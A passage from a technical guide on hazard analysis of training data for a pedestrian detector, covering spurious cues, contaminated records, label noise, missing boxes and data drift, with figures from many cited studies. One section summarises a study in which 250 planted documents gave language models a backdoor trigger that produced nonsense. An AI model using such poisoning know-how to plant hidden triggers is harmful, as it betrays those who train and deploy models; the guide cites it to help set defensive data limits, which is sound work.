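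| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the worst internal score performed best on images from Indiana. Because the researchers deliberately changed the difference in rates, this is strong evidence that models exploited it. But the Indiana results are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

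DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case, in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Many early Covid-19 models learned from data like this. The researchers recreated such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

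DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer spurious cues in a second dataset, whose images all came from one region of Spain, but models trained on it also did poorly elsewhere. They also found that some spurious cues carry over to new hospitals. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model could rely on it and still do well in an external test.

Later work shows how hard these cues are to remove. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove known cues by avoiding large age differences and low-resolution images and by cropping each image to the lungs, but the models still learned to recognise the source. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors for specific cues. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset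 assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful collection therefore seems to help, although these detectors find only the cues their designers chose. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that more data may not help, and offers software that selects suspicious images for people to check.

The pedestrian detector could have the same fault. Suppose a team combines equal numbers of city and rural images, with each set taken by a different camera. Pedestrians appear in 80% of the city images and 5% of the rural ones. A model could then judge whether a pedestrian was present with 87.5% accuracy by recognising the camera alone. A detector that relied partly on this cue could miss people on rural roads. Unlike a leaked test set, a spurious cue creates a hazard, and a test set from the same two cameras would hide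 it.

### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

The guideword "as well as" can prompt a team to look for a spurious cue, but someone still has to think of the specific cue. Zech and colleagues found that a model could tell which of two departments in the same hospital an image came from with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand. A HAZOP meeting with the same people might not have found it.

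The guideword is more useful when the team applies it to the source of the data and asks what else changes with the source. Even if nobody can answer, the team can run two checks. It can calculate how well the source alone predicts the label, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospitals, and it can train a small model to identify the source from the image. If both predictions are accurate, the images contain a spurious cue that the detector could use. The team can then give each source the same share of pedestrians, or keep all the images from one source for testing.

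These checks would catch the reflective vests from the earlier example indirectly. They would show that nearly all the night-time pedestrians came from staged filming, which would be reason enough to look at those images. But the checks need a record of each image's source, and they miss cues that every source shares. The chest drains described earlier are one such cue, because doctors at many hospitals use them to treat a collapsed lung.

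### Contaminated records: number or share?

Contaminated records are records that should not be in the dataset, such as tampered images. A specification might limit them to a percentage of the data, but that may be the wrong measure.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted training documents that taught a model to produce nonsense after a particular phrase. With 250 of these documents, the attack worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack did not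 work reliably on any of the models.

A fixed percentage limit on contamination permits more bad records as a dataset grows. A specification that allowed 0.001% of the text to be contaminated would permit about 71 planted documents of average length for the smallest model and 1,550 for the largest. That limit would have stopped the attack on the smallest model, but on the largest it would have allowed six times as many documents as the attack needed.

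One likely reason the clean data did not dilute the effect is that almost none of it contained the phrase, so nothing contradicted what the model learned from the planted documents. The same could happen by accident. If annotators draw pedestrian boxes around 250 shop mannequins, a million more images without mannequins will not correct the mistake. This is only an analogy, because the study tested deliberate attacks on language models, not accidents in image data. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

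Share still matters when the contamination is spread out and has no consistent pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of a language model's training data and measured how much worse it became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

C and a are constants for a given model at a given stage of training. In a simple theory, a is 2 because the corruption moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best weights the error grows with the square of the distance from them. Halving the corrupted share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme values in the data. In one of their mathematical models, a can be 2/3 or 3/2 for the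 same kind of data, depending on how much data there is for each parameter. Halving the corrupted share then reduces the damage by 37% or 65%, respectively. Even for this kind of contamination, a percentage limit that works for one model may not suit another.

The effect of leaked test questions also seems to depend on their share of the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to training data and found that the higher scores came from memorisation. Training for longer on fresh data weakened the effect.

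Contamination can also raise or lower a measurement. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) examines price movements around events detected by software, some of which had never happened. The false events raised one measure from 0.068 to 0.082 and lowered another from 0.79 to 0.48. A team therefore cannot assume that results from contaminated test data are underestimates. If labelling software wrongly draws boxes around lamp posts in both the training and test sets, a detector that learns the mistake will score better than one that does not.

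Small numbers of bad records are hard to find by sampling. If 250 of a million images are contaminated, a reviewer who opens 500 at random has a 12% chance of seeing at least one. A 95% chance would take about 12,000 images. A data specification should therefore limit the number of records that share an unwanted pattern, as well as the overall percentage of bad records. To set that number for a pedestrian detector, the team would have to add known bad images to the training data and measure how many it takes to change the detector's behaviour.

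## What happens when labels are wrong, missing or inconsistent?

A dataset can contain the right images in the right proportions and still have bad labels. An annotator may label an adult as a child, overlook someone in the shadows, or draw a box that cuts off a person's legs. The entry "wrong label" in the worksheet by Qi and colleagues could cover all three errors, but two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different detectors.

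### Random, class-dependent and case-dependent noise

Researchers call labels that differ from the truth "label noise" and classify it by what affects the chance of an error. Random noise gives every label the same chance of being wrong, as when a faulty export script corrupts one label in twenty. With class-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the true class. For example, annotators may overlook real pedestrians more often than they draw boxes around empty road. With case-dependent noise, it also depends on the individual image, so a person in dark clothes at night is more likely to go unlabelled than a person at noon.

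Label errors in real datasets can depend on the example being labelled. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs. The test ruled out the assumption that the label errors were independent of the image. The survey also warns that some methods for training on noisy labels could do considerably worse on errors that depend on the example than on random ones.

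### How noise moves the decision boundary

Suppose the last stage of the detector decides whether an image patch shows a pedestrian. Let η be the true probability that a patch with a given appearance shows one. It is close to 1 for a clear view of a person and might be 0.5 for a blurred shape. Let ρ₁ be the chance that an annotator fails to label a real pedestrian, and ρ₀ the chance that an annotator labels a pedestrian where there is none.

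A patch can get the label "pedestrian" in two ways. Either it shows a pedestrian and the annotator labels it correctly, which has probability (1 − ρ₁)η, or it shows no pedestrian and the annotator labels one anyway, which has probability ρ₀(1 − η). The probability of the label is the sum:

η′ = (1 − ρ₁)η + ρ₀(1 − η)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that this formula holds even when ρ₁ and ρ₀ vary from case to case. A flexible model trained on enough noisy data learns η′ instead of η.

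If both error rates equal ρ, the formula becomes:

η′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ρ)(η − 0.5)

If ρ is below 0.5, η′ is above 0.5 exactly when η is. A detector that fires above 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels.

Suppose that annotators miss 20% of pedestrians and never label one that isn't there, so ρ₁ = 0.2 and ρ₀ = 0. Then η′ = 0.8η, which exceeds 0.5 only when η exceeds 0.625. Patches with η between 0.5 and 0.625 probably show a pedestrian, but the detector does not fire on any of them. Collecting more images labelled with the same error rates would not help, because the model would only learn η′ more precisely. If the team knows the error rates, it can lower the firing threshold to 0.4, which restores the original boundary at η = 0.5.

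Menon and colleagues also prove that equal error rates are harmless only at a threshold of 0.5. With random noise of 10%, the score η′ cannot exceed 0.9, even for a perfectly clear pedestrian, so a car that brakes only when the score exceeds 0.9 would never brake. If a cautious designer sets the threshold at 0.2, the detector fires whenever the true probability η exceeds 0.125, so it raises more false alarms than the designer intended.

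Case-dependent errors can do much more harm than the same number of errors spread evenly. Suppose a dataset shows 900 pedestrians by day and 100 at night, all clear enough for a careful annotator to find. The annotators overlook 5% of the daytime pedestrians and 60% of those at night, so 105 people, or 10.5%, have no box. If the omissions were spread evenly, η′ would be 0.895 for everyone and the detector would find them all. Instead, η′ is 0.95 by day and 0.4 at night, so the detector misses every pedestrian at night. Lowering the threshold far enough to find them would cause extra false alarms by day.

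### Experiments with random noise

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on a fixed set of correctly labelled images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones, then tested them on correctly labelled images. A network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one was still more than 90% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With ten random labels per correct one, accuracy exceeded 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With five, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

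Counting the labels helps explain the MNIST result. Of the 100 random labels added to each correct one, about ten are right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, while each wrong digit gets about ten. The correct digit is slightly more common than any other, and with enough data the network can learn it. When the researchers skewed the errors towards particular digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

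*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit. With K classes and unlimited data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy if the rate of random label errors is below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 90% for classifying ten digits but only 50% for distinguishing pedestrians from background.

These results offer little reassurance about human labelling. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed as they added wrong ones, whereas a real mistake usually replaces a correct label. The network also needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels per correct label, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Most importantly, the errors never depended on the image, so they weren't concentrated in any group of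 images.

Even random label errors can damage a model while barely lowering its accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's answers from pairs in which a person has chosen the better answer. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected pairs. Swapping 10% of pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16.3% was enough to halve the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers for a small model, and swapping 32.6% did the same for a larger one. This fits the formula above, in which equal error rates preserve the order of the two answers but pull the probabilities towards 0.5.

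Which pairs had wrong labels also mattered. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the small model's preference reversed on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% after swapping the 30% with the widest gaps.

### Missing and displaced boxes

In object detection, any part of an image without a box counts as background, so a pedestrian the annotator forgets to box becomes a background example. Boxes around nothing are much rarer than forgotten boxes, which makes this close to the case where ρ₁ = 0.2 and ρ₀ = 0.

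Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured missing and badly fitting pedestrian boxes in the KITTI driving dataset. They asked annotators to mark every visible pedestrian in 1,497 images, then collected an average of 48 answers per box about what it showed. The original labels had 896 pedestrian boxes. Under the study's main counting rule, another 228 pedestrians had no box, and 156 had a box that fitted badly. If all 896 original boxes mark real pedestrians, the original annotators missed about 20% of pedestrians (228 out of 1,124).

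The number of overlooked pedestrians depends heavily on what the specification requires. It falls to 42 if the specification covers only tall, unmistakable pedestrians, and rises to 683 if it covers everyone, including people in regions that KITTI's creators marked "don't care". Leaving the people in those regions without boxes followed KITTI's rules, so it was not a deviation from the design intent.

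*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other objects and three more datasets. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original labels. "Clear objects" are at least 40 pixels tall and have an agreement score of at least 0.8 among annotators.

| Dataset | Missing, all objects | Misaligned, all objects | Wrong class, all objects | Missing, clear objects | Misaligned, clear objects | Wrong class, clear objects |
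|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that missing labels are the main problem in all four datasets. This is true when all objects are counted, but among clear objects, misaligned boxes are more common than missing labels in three of the four. People close to the car look large, so the figures for clear objects may matter more for emergency braking. Wrong class labels are the rarest error throughout.

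*Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (2024) tested how a detector for bleeding inside the skull is affected by errors in the bounding boxes in its training data. The researchers shrank, enlarged or shifted the boxes by up to 10%, or removed some of them. Missing boxes did the most harm to the detector's robustness, but even slight errors in size made the boxes it predicted less precise.

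Small errors in size matter if the car estimates distance from the height of a box. A person of known height looks half as tall at twice the distance, so a box that is 10% too short makes someone 30 metres ahead seem to be about 33 metres ahead. Errors in both directions may largely cancel out in training, but if every annotator cuts off the feet, the detector learns to do the same. A common check would accept these boxes because it only requires the area two boxes share to be at least half of the total area they cover. For a box that is 10% too short but otherwise perfect, the figure is 90%.

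### Finding errors with confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so teams often use a model to pick out suspicious ones. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method, which needs only the existing labels and a model that outputs probabilities.

1. Divide the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and apply it to the fourth. Repeat this until every example has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
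2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Compare each example with the thresholds. If its probability for a class reaches the threshold, count it as probably belonging to that class. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave it out.
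4. Put the counts in a table of given labels against probable classes. Examples whose label and probable class differ are suspected errors. Rescaling the counts to match the number of labels in each class gives an estimate of how common each kind of error is.
5. Rank the suspects by how much more probable the model finds another class than the given label. Then review them or remove them and retrain.

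The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the average is 0.8 for patches labeled "pedestrian" and 0.9 for those labeled "background". A background patch with a pedestrian probability of 0.85 is suspect, but one with a probability of 0.6 is not, even though the model predicts a pedestrian.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error exactly if the model's probabilities are good enough and the chance of an error depends only on the true class. The second condition fails for the 1,000 pedestrians in the earlier example. Suppose the model learns η′ perfectly and gives daytime pedestrians a probability of 0.95 and night-time ones 0.4. The threshold for "pedestrian", averaged over the 855 daytime and 40 night-time pedestrians who have labels, is about 0.93. The method flags all 45 unlabelled daytime pedestrians but none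 of the 60 at night, because the model has learned the annotators' pattern of omissions and gives night-time pedestrians a probability below the threshold.

Better analysis of the same labels cannot fully solve this. A probability of 0.4 could mean that the patches are blurred and 40% of them show pedestrians, or that they all show pedestrians and annotators skipped 60% of them. Someone has to look at the images again, preferably by sampling from each lighting condition and including images the method did not flag.

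Tests on real errors also give worse results than tests on artificial ones. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) reports that an adapted version of confident learning typically recognised more than 90% of the missing and spurious boxes deliberately introduced at a low rate into farming datasets. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested three other error finders on real mistakes, and none did as well as listing the detector's unmatched boxes in order of confidence. On KITTI, at the best setting, that list found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were real errors.

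An error finder based on a detector also cannot suggest a person the detector misses. In the 2025 study, there were 330 pedestrian errors by one stricter count, but the two detectors proposed boxes for only 186 and 260 of them. Simple correction methods can also add errors. When Penquitt and colleagues relied on a single question, "Is the object a pedestrian?", with 11 answers per box, the process introduced several hundred new errors.

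### Wrong labels in test sets

Label errors in a test set can change which model a team chooses, even though they do not change the model itself. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. They showed flagged examples to five paid workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

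These figures are minimums because nobody reviewed most of the labels. For ImageNet, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the images. Experts then examined a sample of images that confident learning had not flagged and found problems with 16% of those labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. Confident learning had therefore missed roughly 70% of the problems, although more than half of those it missed were images with two appropriate labels.

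Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but the ranking changed sharply on the images whose original labels were wrong. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. One explanation is that larger models are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes.

To see when this would affect the choice of model, the researchers randomly removed correctly labelled images from the test set, which raised the share of images whose original labels were wrong. That share started at 2.9%, and when it reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspected label errors, and that may have favoured ResNet-50 and its close relatives.

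New labels had a larger effect on KITTI. A YOLOv8 detector trained on the original labels scored 74.7 on those labels but 26.7 on the new ones from the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false detections were real objects that nobody had labelled. It ranked above YOLOv8 on the new labels, but the order of detectors changed little on the other datasets. A team that uses incomplete labels to choose a pedestrian detector could reject the one that finds more people.

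### Is "incorrect label" one deviation or several?

In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. They identified 18 types of error in labelling driving data and grouped them under completeness, accuracy and consistency. A safety expert at a carmaker compared this classification to a catalogue of failure modes.

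The 18 types mix faults in labels with their causes. A HAZOP team would put "wrong class label" and "bounding-box errors" in the deviation column, but "missing feedback loop" and "insufficient guidance" in the cause column, because they describe how people work rather than the data. Saeeda and colleagues also dropped problems that came up three times or fewer in the interviews, so a rare but dangerous fault might not be on the list.

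For the pedestrian detector, "incorrect label" covers at least the following deviations, which differ in their effects and remedies.

| Guideword and parameter | Example | Possible effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | Annotators overlook people at night | The detector misses similar people | Search a sample of night images again |
| As well as, boxes | Annotators label people on posters | The car brakes for a poster | Add posters to the labelling rules |
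| Other than, class | An adult has the label "child" | None, if the car brakes the same way for both | Correct the label if another function uses it |
| Less, box height | Boxes leave out the feet | The car overestimates the distance | Measure the average error in height, not only the overlap |
| Less, detail | One box surrounds three people | The detector reports one person | Require a box for each person |
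| Less, consistency | Only some annotators include umbrellas | Box widths vary unpredictably | Write a rule and have two people label the same images |

A team also needs to check whether the errors are concentrated in a particular class, condition or annotator's work. One interviewee described systematically wrong labels on a subset of objects, such as red cars. Another described annotators who approved suggestions from automatic tools without really checking them. The worksheet therefore needs a separate missing-box rate for each condition that matters for braking.

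### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree because the image does not show the right answer clearly. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a dataset in which three dermatologists reviewed each of 716 cases. All three considered the photographs good enough to assess in only 318 cases (44%).

Disagreement also limits what a test can measure. Suppose 55% of experts would call a shape a pedestrian. The best possible answer agrees with a randomly chosen expert 55% of the time, and a coin toss agrees 50% of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that in medicine and other subjective fields, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the reference answers are very uncertain. A low score on such cases is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad.

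In other cases, people disagree because they want different things. HH-RLHF is a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of its labels are noise. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreements in two other preference datasets and found many sensible reasons for disagreeing, including taste, the format of an answer and when a chatbot should refuse a request. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be honest disagreement, and correcting those labels would replace one person's preference with another's.

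Preferences can also be unstable. Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers from HH-RLHF and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. Asking annotators to confirm their own labels may therefore catch few mistakes.

One way to record disagreement between annotators is to use a soft label, which gives the share of them who chose each class. If five of 11 annotators see a pedestrian in a dark shape, a majority vote labels the shape "background", the same as an empty road. A soft label of 0.45 for "pedestrian" shows that almost half of them saw a person, so the designers can decide how cautious the car should be.

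Soft labels have their own errors. In the KITTI pedestrian study, 11 answers per box gave a 95% confidence interval about 0.41 wide on average, so the true value behind a recorded 0.45 could easily be 0.3 or 0.6. Raising the average to 48 answers narrowed the interval to 0.24 but took about two minutes of annotators' time per box. Showing annotators a suggested class can also hide disagreement. When Penquitt and colleagues did this for kitchen objects in COCO, the average probability of the suggested class was 16.8 percentage points higher than without the suggestion. They found no such effect in KITTI.

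In a HAZOP, the action depends on why annotators disagree. A new rule can settle how to label the person astride a bicycle, but if annotators disagree because an image is too dark, a rule would make the labels more consistent but not more accurate. In that case, the team should use the worksheet to examine what the car does when a shape might be a person.

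## What happens when the data is out of date?

In 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway, and 49 people died. SCSC lists out-of-date airport charts as a cause. A chart that is correct when printed can become wrong when the airport changes. Similarly, a training dataset can conform to its design intent when a safety team approves the detector and deviate from it a year later, even if none of its files have changed.

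The design intent for the pedestrian detector excludes images more than three years old. A computer can check that limit from the timestamps, but it is only a rough substitute for comparing the data with the road, because some streets look the same for a decade while others change in a month. A team uses the guideword "too late" to ask what has changed since collection, and "too early" to ask whether anyone collected, released or deleted data too soon.

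### New inputs and new meanings

Suppose the labelling rules count scooter riders as pedestrians, and a new kind of scooter with a seat and a windscreen goes on sale. Scenes that never occurred before now occur every day, so P(x) has changed. The detector may miss the new riders. The old labels are still correct, so the dataset only needs new images.

Now suppose annotators also record whether each pedestrian has priority over the car, so that the car can slow down early. The law then changes to give priority to people waiting at a junction as well as people already crossing. The streets look the same, so P(x) barely changes, but P(y | x) changes. If a photograph shows a woman waiting at a junction, its "no priority" label was correct before the change and is now wrong. The box around her is still correct, so one change in the world can make one kind of label wrong without affecting another.

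The three-year limit does not prevent this. If the images are spread evenly over three years and the law changed one year ago, two-thirds of the people waiting at junctions have the old label. A model that learns these proportions gives a person waiting at a junction a one-third chance of having priority, so the car does not slow down. New labels outnumber old ones only after 18 months. Relabelling the old images would fix the problem at once.

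A change of meaning can make a model's predictions worse than chance. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up. Models trained on data from an early period had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 on a later one, which means that they usually rated a caller who stayed as more likely to hang up than one who did hang up. Between the two periods, the centre had changed its staffing and its workers had gained experience. Adding operational measures as inputs raised the AUC to 0.715 for one type of model and 0.549 for another, so part of the change in meaning probably came from conditions that were missing from the first models' inputs.

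Whether a change affects P(x) or P(y | x) can therefore depend on what the data records. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* warns that a model trained on Covid-19 patients before vaccination would overestimate deaths afterwards. If the records omit vaccination, P(y | x) changes, because the same inputs now carry a lower risk than the old outcomes show. If the records include it, P(x) changes, because vaccinated patients are a new kind of input, and the old outcomes remain correct for unvaccinated patients.

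### Measurements of decay

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on the earlier years of five datasets and tested them on later years. The table compares the models' scores on the later years with their scores on held-out examples from the training years. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where they are AUC.

| Task | Years covered | Training years | Later years |
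|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student from a yearbook portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

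Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which model performance falls over time, so their results show how large the decay can be but not how common it is. Performance also does not always keep falling as the gap between training data and new data widens. The yearbook model, trained on portraits from before 1970, did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. None of the special training methods they tested consistently beat ordinary training.

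Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for decay in data without any abrupt changes. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and applied four types of model to each. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each one trained a model on a year of data ending at a random date t₀, then tested it dT days later. They measured ageing as a ratio of mean squared errors:

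E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled since training. Performance degraded in 91% of the combinations, but that figure covers fewer separate problems than it seems to, because 15 of the datasets cover airports and 11 cover shares. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. How long a dataset stays useful therefore depends partly on the model, so a single expiry date may not suit every model that uses the data.

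Recent clinical studies show that the choice of metric can hide a model's ageing. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The AUC of one system, which predicts which patients will need intensive care, was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope fell much faster, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. At 0.71, if the calibration is otherwise correct, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 83%.

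*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a similar pattern for a model that predicts severe tooth loss from survey answers. Between 2016 and 2024, the AUC of the unchanged model fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than there were. Calibration does not always worsen first, however. The AUC of Kopanitsa's imaging system fell from 0.86 to 0.79, while its calibration slope fell only from 1.03 to 0.89.

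The same thing could happen to the pedestrian detector. If every score drifted downwards, its mean average precision could stay the same while more pedestrians scored below the braking threshold.

### Detecting drift

Labels often arrive late or cost money, so many drift detectors compare only inputs or model outputs. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built one for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. They ran the model on older and newer patients and compared the two sets of predictions using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

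MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are random predictions from the older set, b and b′ are from the newer set, and k is a score for how similar two predictions are. If both sets have the same distribution, predictions are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. A statistical test then checks whether the measured value is larger than chance would produce.

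The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and these were accompanied by a 0.12 drop in AUC for patients with respiratory disease. It found no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020 when it used a moving 14-day window.

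Detected drift does not necessarily mean that the system is less safe. In November, the pedestrian detector receives far more dark images than in July, so a drift detector will probably raise an alarm. If the training data covers night well, the pedestrian detector may still find people in the dark as well as before. Vela and colleagues found models whose errors hardly changed for several years despite drift in the data, and concluded that drift alone should not trigger retraining.

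Sample size also affects whether the alarm goes off. Suppose that 25% of the training images show night scenes and the true share on the road is now 27%. With 500 new images, the difference is about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. With 50,000, it is about ten standard errors, and the alarm is almost certain, although the danger is the same in both cases. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used X-rays from around the time Covid-19 emerged, confirms that detection depends heavily on sample size.

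The absence of an alarm from a drift detector is also weak evidence of safety. The change in the priority law does not alter the images, so no test on images alone can detect it. Comparing outputs can also fail to reveal people the model misses. If the model gives riders of the new scooter the same low scores as lamp posts, its outputs look much as they did before.

The team has to label fresh images and measure the miss rate to find out whether the detector has become less safe. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4%, it needs about 1,100 labelled pedestrians from each period, and as many again for every group it wants to check separately. Drift detectors are still useful for deciding which images to label first. However, much of the evidence for them comes from simulations, and *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*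 recommends testing them on past shifts in a deployed product before relying on them.

### Retraining can lose rare old cases

Using an age limit to replace old data deletes rare cases along with obsolete ones. Suppose heavy snow falls in one winter out of five, independently of other winters. The chance that a three-year window contains none is 0.8³, or 51%. If the design intent requires snow scenes and forbids images older than three years, then about half the time the team cannot meet both requirements with its own recordings, even though a six-year-old photograph of a child in the snow would still be a good example.

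Continuing to train an existing model on new data alone can have the same effect, even if the old files remain on disk. Each update adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new images, and nothing penalises new errors on the old ones. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting". Old data seems to help where it is still accurate and to hurt where meanings have changed. On the satellite images, Yao and colleagues got 44.3% accuracy in later years by training on one period after another, against 54.1% by training on all past years together. On the titles of research papers, training in sequence did better, with 50.3% against 45.9%.

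Using only recent data can also make a model's performance decline faster. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), the performance of a clinical model trained only on the latest year of data fell by 11.5% within two years, compared with 2.64% for the paper's method. Vela and colleagues saw larger seasonal swings in error when they trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a full year.

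These studies report averages, so they do not measure how many rare cases a model stops handling correctly after retraining. A detector could improve overall but become worse at finding children in snow. To check for this, the team can keep a fixed test set of rare cases whose labels are still valid and compare the miss rate on it before and after each retraining. The team can also exempt rare images from the age limit.

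Data can be too new as well. One of Kopanitsa's systems predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the confirmed diagnosis typically arrives 3 to 14 days later. If a hospital retrained the model on last week's records and treated every missing diagnosis as "no sepsis", it would train the model on wrong labels for some patients with sepsis.

### "Early" and "late" in the published tables

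Version 3.7 of the SCSC guidance defines timeliness as data being "as up to date as required", but gives it only the guidewords "loss" and "partial loss". "Too early" and "too late" come under lifetime and several other properties. The detailed notes for timeliness include "latency", "lag" and "real-time", which concern how fast data arrives, while those for lifetime include "expiry date" and "half-life". A team that relied on the notes would probably discuss old images under lifetime, even though the definition of timeliness covers them.

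"Loss of timeliness" also does not identify the remedy, which may be to add to an old image, relabel it, keep it or delete it. The table separates these cases for the pedestrian detector and gives the closest pair in version 3.7.

| Deviation | Closest pair | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images added too late | Loss of timeliness | No image shows the new scooter | Collect images of it |
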